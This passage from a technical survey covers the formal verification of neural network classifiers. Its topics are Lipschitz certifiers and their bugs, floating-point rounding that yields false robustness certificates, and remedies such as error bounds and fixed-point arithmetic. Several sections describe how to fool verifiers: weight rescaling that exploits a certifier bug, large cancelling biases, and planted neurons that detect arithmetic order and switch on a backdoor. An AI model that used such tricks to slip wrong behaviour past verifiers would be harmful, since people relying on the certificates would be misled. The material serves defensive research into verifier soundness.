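For each pair of classes, the certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L for the difference between their scores. If the winning class leads every other class by more than εL, no input perturbation of size ε can change the predicted class. To find L, the certifier multiplies the operator norms of the layers, where the operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It can ignore the ReLUs because they never increase distances.

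These limits can be very loose. For r, the product is about 1,697, although the slope of r never exceeds 400. At x = 0.2, where the output is 0.5, this method guarantees a positive output only within 0.0003 of that point. The method is useful mainly for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

Leino and colleagues, who developed the method, had written an earlier certifier without a machine-checked proof. Tobler and colleagues found two bugs in it. One made it certify any output in which all scores are equal, even though a tiny change can then alter the answer. The other made it compute far too small a limit for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited the second bug by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were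 correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The design was also flawed because it estimated operator norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 1 and another by 3 has norm 3. Starting from the vector (1, 0.1), power iteration gives 1.04, then 2.14, then 2.98. A program that stops at any of these values underestimates the norm and may issue false certificates.

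Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and finally takes further square roots to undo the replacements. For the same matrix it gives 3.16, then 3.009, then 3.00006, and each value is a valid upper bound.

The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The programmer states what the code must achieve, and Dafny checks a proof that it does so for every possible input. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no uncontrolled rounding. These fractions grow longer with every multiplication, so after each iteration the certifier cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds a proven limit on the resulting error.

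The proof reduces precision only slightly. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the certifier certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the certifier by Leino and colleagues. Attacks showed that the true share of robust images was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Certifying each image takes about 8 milliseconds once the limits are known, but computing the limits took 20 minutes for a classifier of clothing images and hours for one of small colour photographs.

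The method's main limitation is that the certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The photograph classifier classified only 57.7% of images correctly, about 30 points below the best networks trained for this kind of robustness. Users also have to trust Dafny, a few mathematical facts that the proof assumes, and the formal statement of robustness. That statement describes a network that runs without rounding, and Murray has since found false certificates caused by rounding in the network itself.

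Murray also replaces the slow exact fractions with 64-bit arithmetic and keeps track of the rounding error. This makes Gram iteration faster by orders of magnitude, and a proof in the theorem prover Rocq shows that the result never falls below the true norm. But the proof covers only the method. The program is ordinary Python code, so users again have to trust the implementation.

### Testing a verifier by running the network

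Some errors are easy to find without a proof. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares each neuron's value with the bounds it computed. If a value lies clearly outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong, even if the network meets its specification. This test can reveal a bug in a layer such as average pooling before the bug causes a false "verified". It does not catch every error, as ACT's ten wrong answers in 2026 show.

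A similar test would have exposed the region with gaps, by drawing random states from the intended region and checking whether the code covered each one. The code skipped 47% of the states, so ten samples would have missed the bug with a probability of only about 0.002. None of the other remedies would catch this bug if they started from the same wrong description.

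## Rounding in the deployed network

Even a bug-free verifier that computes without rounding can certify a network that violates its specification in use. Its proof covers a mathematical function, but the computer that runs the network rounds after almost every operation and may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Such a proof is sound in real arithmetic, but it is sound for the deployed network only if it covers the outputs that the actual hardware and software produce.

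The running example shows the difference if its dip moves from 0.7 to 0.6 and its factor falls to 500:

```
g(x) = 0.5 - 500 relu(x - 0.599) + 1000 relu(x - 0.6) - 500 relu(x - 0.601)
```

In real arithmetic, the lowest output is exactly 0, at x = 0.6, so g satisfies its specification. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output there is about -0.000023 because the stored constants are slightly inaccurate. A verifier that reads the stored constants would find this violation but miss the errors that arise when the network multiplies and adds.

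### How large the error can be

Each neuron multiplies its n inputs z by weights w and adds up the products. Murray builds on a standard bound for the error in such a sum:

```
|computed sum - exact sum| <= γ (|w1 z1| + ... + |wn zn|),    γ = (1 + u)^n - 1
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2^-24, or about 0.00000006, and γ is close to n × u. For a sum of 50 products, as in the hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, γ is about 0.000003. The formula leaves out a far smaller error that occurs when a product is extremely close to zero. The bound holds for any order in which the computer adds the products.

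The bound on the rounding error is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be much larger than the sum of the products themselves. At x = 1, g adds -200.5, 400, -199.5 and 0.5. The result is 0.5, but the absolute values add up to 800.5. Each product goes through at most four roundings, so the error is at most 4u × 800.5, or about 0.00019. The rounded constants can contribute another 0.00006, for a total of about 0.00025. In a deeper network, each layer passes on the errors of the layers before it and may enlarge them.

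### Ordinary networks, chosen images

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that errors of this size can make the answers of MIPVerify, a complete verifier, wrong. They trained two small convolutional classifiers with PGD adversarial training, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and did not tamper with the weights.

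They did choose the images with care. For each of 32 test images per classifier, they looked for an image that MIPVerify would only just certify, in three steps:

1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify still certified it, but would no longer do so if they reduced the brightness factor by another 0.0000001.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the darkened image closest to a different label.
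3. They ran the network on that changed image and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping those that lowered the margin.

They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. In 82 of the resulting 320 cases, they found an allowed image that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The photograph classifier accounted for 66 of these cases. The Winograd method, a faster convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the other four methods together failed in 50 of 256.

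Most failed searches did not get close enough to the boundary, often because MIPVerify timed out. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the second step produced an image with a margin below about 0.0000008 in the implementation under attack. In 18 of them, the network already misclassified the image before the random changes began.

The incomplete verifier CROWN did better on the digits. It certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the boundary. The loose bounds happened to leave some room for rounding errors.

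### Networks that react to their environment

An attacker who controls the weights can do far more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted neurons in a digit classifier that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. If a neuron detects the chosen condition, it switches on a backdoor that changes the classifier's answers. The detectors compute these sums, where ω is 2^24 for 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 for 64-bit arithmetic:

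```
Precision:  ω + 1 - ω
Order1:     ω/4 four times, then 1, then -ω/4 four times, all repeated 15 times
Order2:     2/512 added 512 times, then ω, then -ω
Order3:     1 added 512 times, then ω, then -ω
```

The Precision network had a test accuracy of 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Szász and his co-authors tried the other three networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The table gives the accuracy of the Order1 network.

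| Environment | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On three of the four platforms, changing only the number of images per run switched the backdoor on or off, because the library then adds the numbers in a different order. The Order2 backdoor appeared in one of the eight environments and the Order3 backdoor in none, since few orders of addition trigger it.

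Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. Each of the four networks has a planted behaviour that produces wrong answers in some possible deployment, so a verifier that is sound for every deployment should certify no image. All ten set-ups passed this test on Order1, four passed on Order2, and none passed on Order3 or Precision. The Order3 failures involve an order of addition that is possible but that none of the eight environments used.

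Outward rounding does not prevent these failures. A shorter version of Order3 shows why:

```
1 + 1 + 2^24 - 2^24
```

When the terms are added from left to right, every intermediate result fits the 32-bit format exactly, so interval arithmetic returns the interval [2, 2]. This is correct for the real-valued sum and for that order of addition. But a computer that starts with 2^24 loses both ones to rounding and returns 0.

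Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for a deployment with a fixed order if the verifier follows the same order. If any order is possible, some sums have results outside the interval. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard. Instead of computing that result exactly, a verifier can use the general error bound from above. For the short sum, this bound allows an error of about 8, which covers the wrong answer of 0 whatever the order. However, the bound is looser, so the verifier might have to return "unknown" here.

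### False certificates from exact arithmetic

Murray asked whether a Lipschitz-based certifier is loose enough to cover the network's rounding errors. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues was a good test case because it computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate would have to come from rounding in the network itself.

False certificates exist for naturally trained networks. Murray found them in three classifiers, of digits, clothing and colour photographs, on which Tobler and colleagues had tested their certifier. The search started from a test image, moved towards the nearest image with a different label, then closed in on the decision boundary. It stopped after finding 30 counterexamples per classifier. In each one, the certifier had guaranteed that no change within some radius would alter the label, but the 32-bit network gave a different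 label to an image within that radius.

The radii ranged from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, whereas the standard radii for these classifiers are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. Murray then ran a PGD attack at the standard radii on every certified test image, allowing only 8-bit pixel values. The attack found no false certificates on any of the three classifiers. The attack can't rule them out, but most test images pass the certifier's check by a margin far larger than the rounding errors could be.

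Murray enlarged the rounding errors in the digit classifier by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it with the biases of the output layer. In real arithmetic this has almost no effect. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, and the rounding errors in the output layer grow in proportion to the values it sums. The gap between the real-valued and the computed outputs grew by a factor of about a million, while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

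The certifier ignores biases when it computes its Lipschitz constants, so its guarantees hardly changed. It certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and PGD refuted 24 of these certificates. PGD refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on the clothing classifier with biases of three million, and 370 (7.9%) on the photograph classifier with biases of four million. These counts are minimums, because PGD may have missed others.

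Rounding thus rarely changes a verdict for ordinary networks and ordinary inputs. Manino and colleagues found similar evidence in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, where they translated competition problems into C code. They had counterexamples for 208 violated specifications, and for 206 of these at least one still worked when they ran the C program. For the other two, none of the known counterexamples worked, which shows that rounding can also remove violations. But if the weights come from an untrusted source, a proof in real arithmetic can't be relied on to hold after rounding.

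### Whether repaired networks are more exposed

A repaired network comes from a trusted source, but it may lack the spare margin that protected Murray's naturally trained classifiers. This is because repair, as Boetius and colleagues define it, minimises an objective such as the change in the weights and requires only that f_sat be zero or more.

If the old weights violate the specification and a repair finds the closest weights that satisfy it, the lowest f_sat of the repaired network is exactly zero. The lowest f_sat changes continuously with the weights. If it were above zero, the weights could therefore move slightly back towards the old ones and still satisfy the specification, so the repair would not have found the closest weights.

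If the objective is the training loss, the same argument applies unless the loss has a minimum inside the permitted region. In practice, a gradient step can overshoot the boundary and leave some margin, and a loop that stops as soon as the verifier accepts the network keeps whatever margin that step produced.

This is an inference, since none of the three studies tested repaired networks, but it suggests that repair can make an attack easier. Jia and Rinard had to darken each image until its lowest margin was almost zero. A repair that ends on the boundary leaves an input with a near-zero margin inside the specification, and a verifier that searches for the worst input will return it.

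How much such a violation matters depends on the requirement. If 0 is a cautious limit on a physical quantity, an output of -0.000001 may be harmless. In a classifier, the same difference between two scores changes the label, and the system that receives the label gets no information about how close the scores were.

### A margin for every input

An engineer can protect a network against rounding by proving two statements about it:

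```
f_sat(real-valued output) >= m                                  for every x in X
|f_sat(deployed output) - f_sat(real-valued output)| <= E       for every x in X
```

If m is at least E, the deployed network satisfies its specification. Any verifier that is sound in real arithmetic can prove the margin m by checking f_sat - m instead of f_sat. Proving the error bound E requires an analysis of rounding errors. For a classifier, E has to allow for errors in both of the scores that f_sat compares, because the two errors may not cancel.

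For g, lowering the factor from 500 to 499.5 raises the lowest real-valued output to 0.0005. The total error stays below 0.0003, so the deployed network then meets its requirement for every 32-bit input from 0 to 1.

The margin has to hold for all allowed inputs, so the final verification should check it. SpecRepair trains towards a margin of 0.0001, but only at the counterexamples it has found. In the earlier repair at x = 0.7001, for example, requiring an output of 0.01 instead of 0 would still leave an output of -0.044 at x = 0.7. Training with a margin at known counterexamples makes the verifier more likely to accept the network with a margin, but it does not prove that the margin holds at other inputs.

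The margin also needs a proof that it is large enough to cover the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a classifier at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 does not guarantee that the claim holds. Murray's large biases, for example, enlarge the errors about a million times, which can make a margin chosen in advance too small.

### A proven bound on the deviation

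Murray calculates such an allowance for fully connected ReLU classifiers. The method goes through the network layer by layer and limits how far the computed values can be from the real ones:

```
D_0 = 0
D_k = a_k D_(k-1) + b_k
```

Here D_k is the largest possible deviation after layer k, measured as a Euclidean distance. a_k is an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch a deviation it receives, and b_k is an upper bound on the rounding error the layer adds. Since larger numbers have larger rounding errors, b_k depends on the largest values that can enter the layer for any allowed input. The method also checks that no value can overflow the number format.

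A certificate then has to connect two runs of the network, one on the original image and one on the changed image. The computed margin on the original image may differ from the real margin by up to E_1. Within a radius ε, the real margin can fall by at most Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The computed margin on the changed image may differ from the real one by up to E_2. The label is therefore safe if

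```
computed margin on the original image > L ε + E_1 + E_2
```

The original certifier checked only Lε. With the extra terms, the new certifier rejects all the known false certificates and certifies nothing on the classifiers with manipulated biases.

On ordinary classifiers, accounting for rounding usually makes the certifier reject only slightly more inputs. An engineer can reduce that number further by also running the network on each test image in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the size of the values and errors. The table shows the share of test inputs that the certifier accepts. HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

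| Data | Real arithmetic only | With worst-case rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The photograph classifier's loss is much larger than that of the classifier for 62 kinds of character because its inputs have larger norms and its radius is smaller. The rounding allowance grows with the input, so it uses up more of the margin. The size of the network does not explain the difference, since both classifiers have the same hidden layers. Certifying one input takes a laptop 2 to 16 milliseconds, after a calculation that takes seconds to a few minutes for each network.

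The certifier covers only robustness to changes measured by Euclidean distance, but the deviation bound does not depend on how the real-valued margin was proved. In principle, a repair loop could take the margin m from another verifier and the deviation bound E from Murray's recursion, even for a requirement such as ACAS Xu property 2.

The bound also assumes that the software rounds each operation to the nearest representable number and that each neuron computes a plain sum of products. The Winograd method breaks the second assumption. TensorFlow breaks another by replacing extremely small results with zero at 32-bit precision, though Murray shows that slightly larger error terms cover this case.

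### ERAN and the choice of precision

The verifier ERAN instead accounts for the network's rounding during bound propagation by widening each product, and this widening compounds from layer to layer. On the photograph classifier, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's version of ERAN left out part of the rounding. For Murray's certifier, this share fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. ERAN also had a much smaller set of changes to check, because Murray gave it a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. Each colour value could change by only about 0.0025 in the box, whereas the ball lets a single value change by up to 0.141. It is therefore fairer to compare how much each tool's share fell than to compare the final shares.

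According to its developers, ERAN's GPU version allows for rounding error under every order of addition. Szász and colleagues tested only CPU versions, which missed the Order3 backdoor. The developers' claim needs checking before anyone relies on it for an untrusted network.

When the network itself ran in 64-bit arithmetic, both tools certified exactly the inputs that they certified in real arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither certified any. Running a small network with trusted weights in 64-bit arithmetic may therefore be the easiest remedy. It needs no retraining, because every 32-bit weight has an exact 64-bit equivalent. The proof is still necessary, since Murray found false certificates in 64-bit arithmetic too, at radii of around 10^-16 to 10^-15.

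### Exact solvers and verification of the code

Complete verifiers could also model rounding. Jia and Rinard discuss mixed-integer programming solvers that compute with exact fractions, but the results would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers this. They consider conservative solvers, which round every bound outwards, more practical. The verifier's encoding of the network would still have to match the software that runs it, and a switch to the Winograd method or a shorter number format could invalidate the encoding.

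FMIPVerify takes this approach with mixed-integer programs that account for floating-point errors. According to Murray, its developers tested it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

Another option is to write the network as a C program and give it to a general software verifier, which analyzes every 32-bit operation. This can reveal errors that a real-valued model misses. For example, the softsign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.9374999 at 15.000003.

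Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 such programs, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. The programs ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC solved 162 and made no errors.

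Most of the successes were on single layers and functions. Of 296 programs built from control networks in the yearly verification competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Later, the 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 programs but made ten errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 without errors. A C program also fixes one order of operations, so even a correct proof would not apply to a GPU library that computes the same layers in a different order.

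### Fixing the order or removing the rounding

Verification becomes easier if engineers restrict how the network runs. If the order of additions is fixed and known, bound propagation can use the same order, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions of this kind. The results for Order1 show that what stays fixed must include the library, the processor and the number of images per run.

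Standard GPU software often does not guarantee a fixed order of operations. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes, such as changes in scheduling and merging several operations into one. Libraries with reproducible operations exist, but they take considerable engineering work and reduce speed. Reproducibility alone also does not make a result verified, because the verifier still has to use the library's order.

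Fixed-point arithmetic stores a number x as the whole number closest to x × 2^f, where f is the number of binary digits after the point. Adding whole numbers is exact unless they overflow, so the order of the additions does not affect the result. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the rule is simple and a verifier can model it.

Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024) tested this for aircraft hardware in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*. They wanted a fixed-point network to choose the same class as the 32-bit original on every test image. This took 11 binary digits after the point for a digit classifier and 13 for ResNet18, a much larger classifier of photographs. They estimated that fixed-point arithmetic on a configurable chip would process about 4.5 times as many images per second as floating-point arithmetic.

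Ordinary 8-bit versions did much worse. They agreed with the original on 85.80% of images for ResNet18 and only 54.69% for the digit classifier.

To carry a certificate over from the original network, an engineer would need a bound on the difference between the two networks for every allowed input. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines this quantity, which plays the same role as E above. For the 8-bit version of the repaired example r, it is at least 1.89, far more than the margin of 0.1. Geyer and colleagues calculated a guaranteed error bound for ResNet18 in fixed-point arithmetic, but it grew so much from layer to layer that they considered it useless in practice. The alternative is to verify the fixed-point network directly, which can be harder than verifying the real-valued one, as an earlier section explained.

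Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the benefits of integer arithmetic on floating-point hardware. Suppose every input to a layer and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. The exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 1/256. If the rounding error is provably below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes the error. The verifier and every implementation then get the same result, whatever order they add the terms in. But the network has to work with such coarse values, and Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying these networks than ordinary ones.

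### Attacks on the deployed code

An attack can run the deployed program itself, with the same library, processor and batch size. It then does not have to model the rounding, and any violation it finds is real if the program gives the same output when run again. Such an attack is therefore a useful addition to a final verification that is sound only in real arithmetic.

A standard PGD attack is not well suited to finding counterexamples caused by rounding, because the gradient does not predict rounding errors. A better attack, suggested by Jia and Rinard's method, starts from the input that the verifier returns as having the lowest real-valued f_sat and makes tiny random changes around it while running the deployed code. Jia and Rinard had to search separately for each of their five implementations, since each had different errors.

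If the attack finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, as with any other falsifier, and applies only to the environment in which the attack ran. On a GPU with PyTorch, the Order1 network would appear accurate under an attack that sends ten images at a time, although it misclassifies almost every image sent alone. An attack would miss the backdoor in Order3 in all eight environments.
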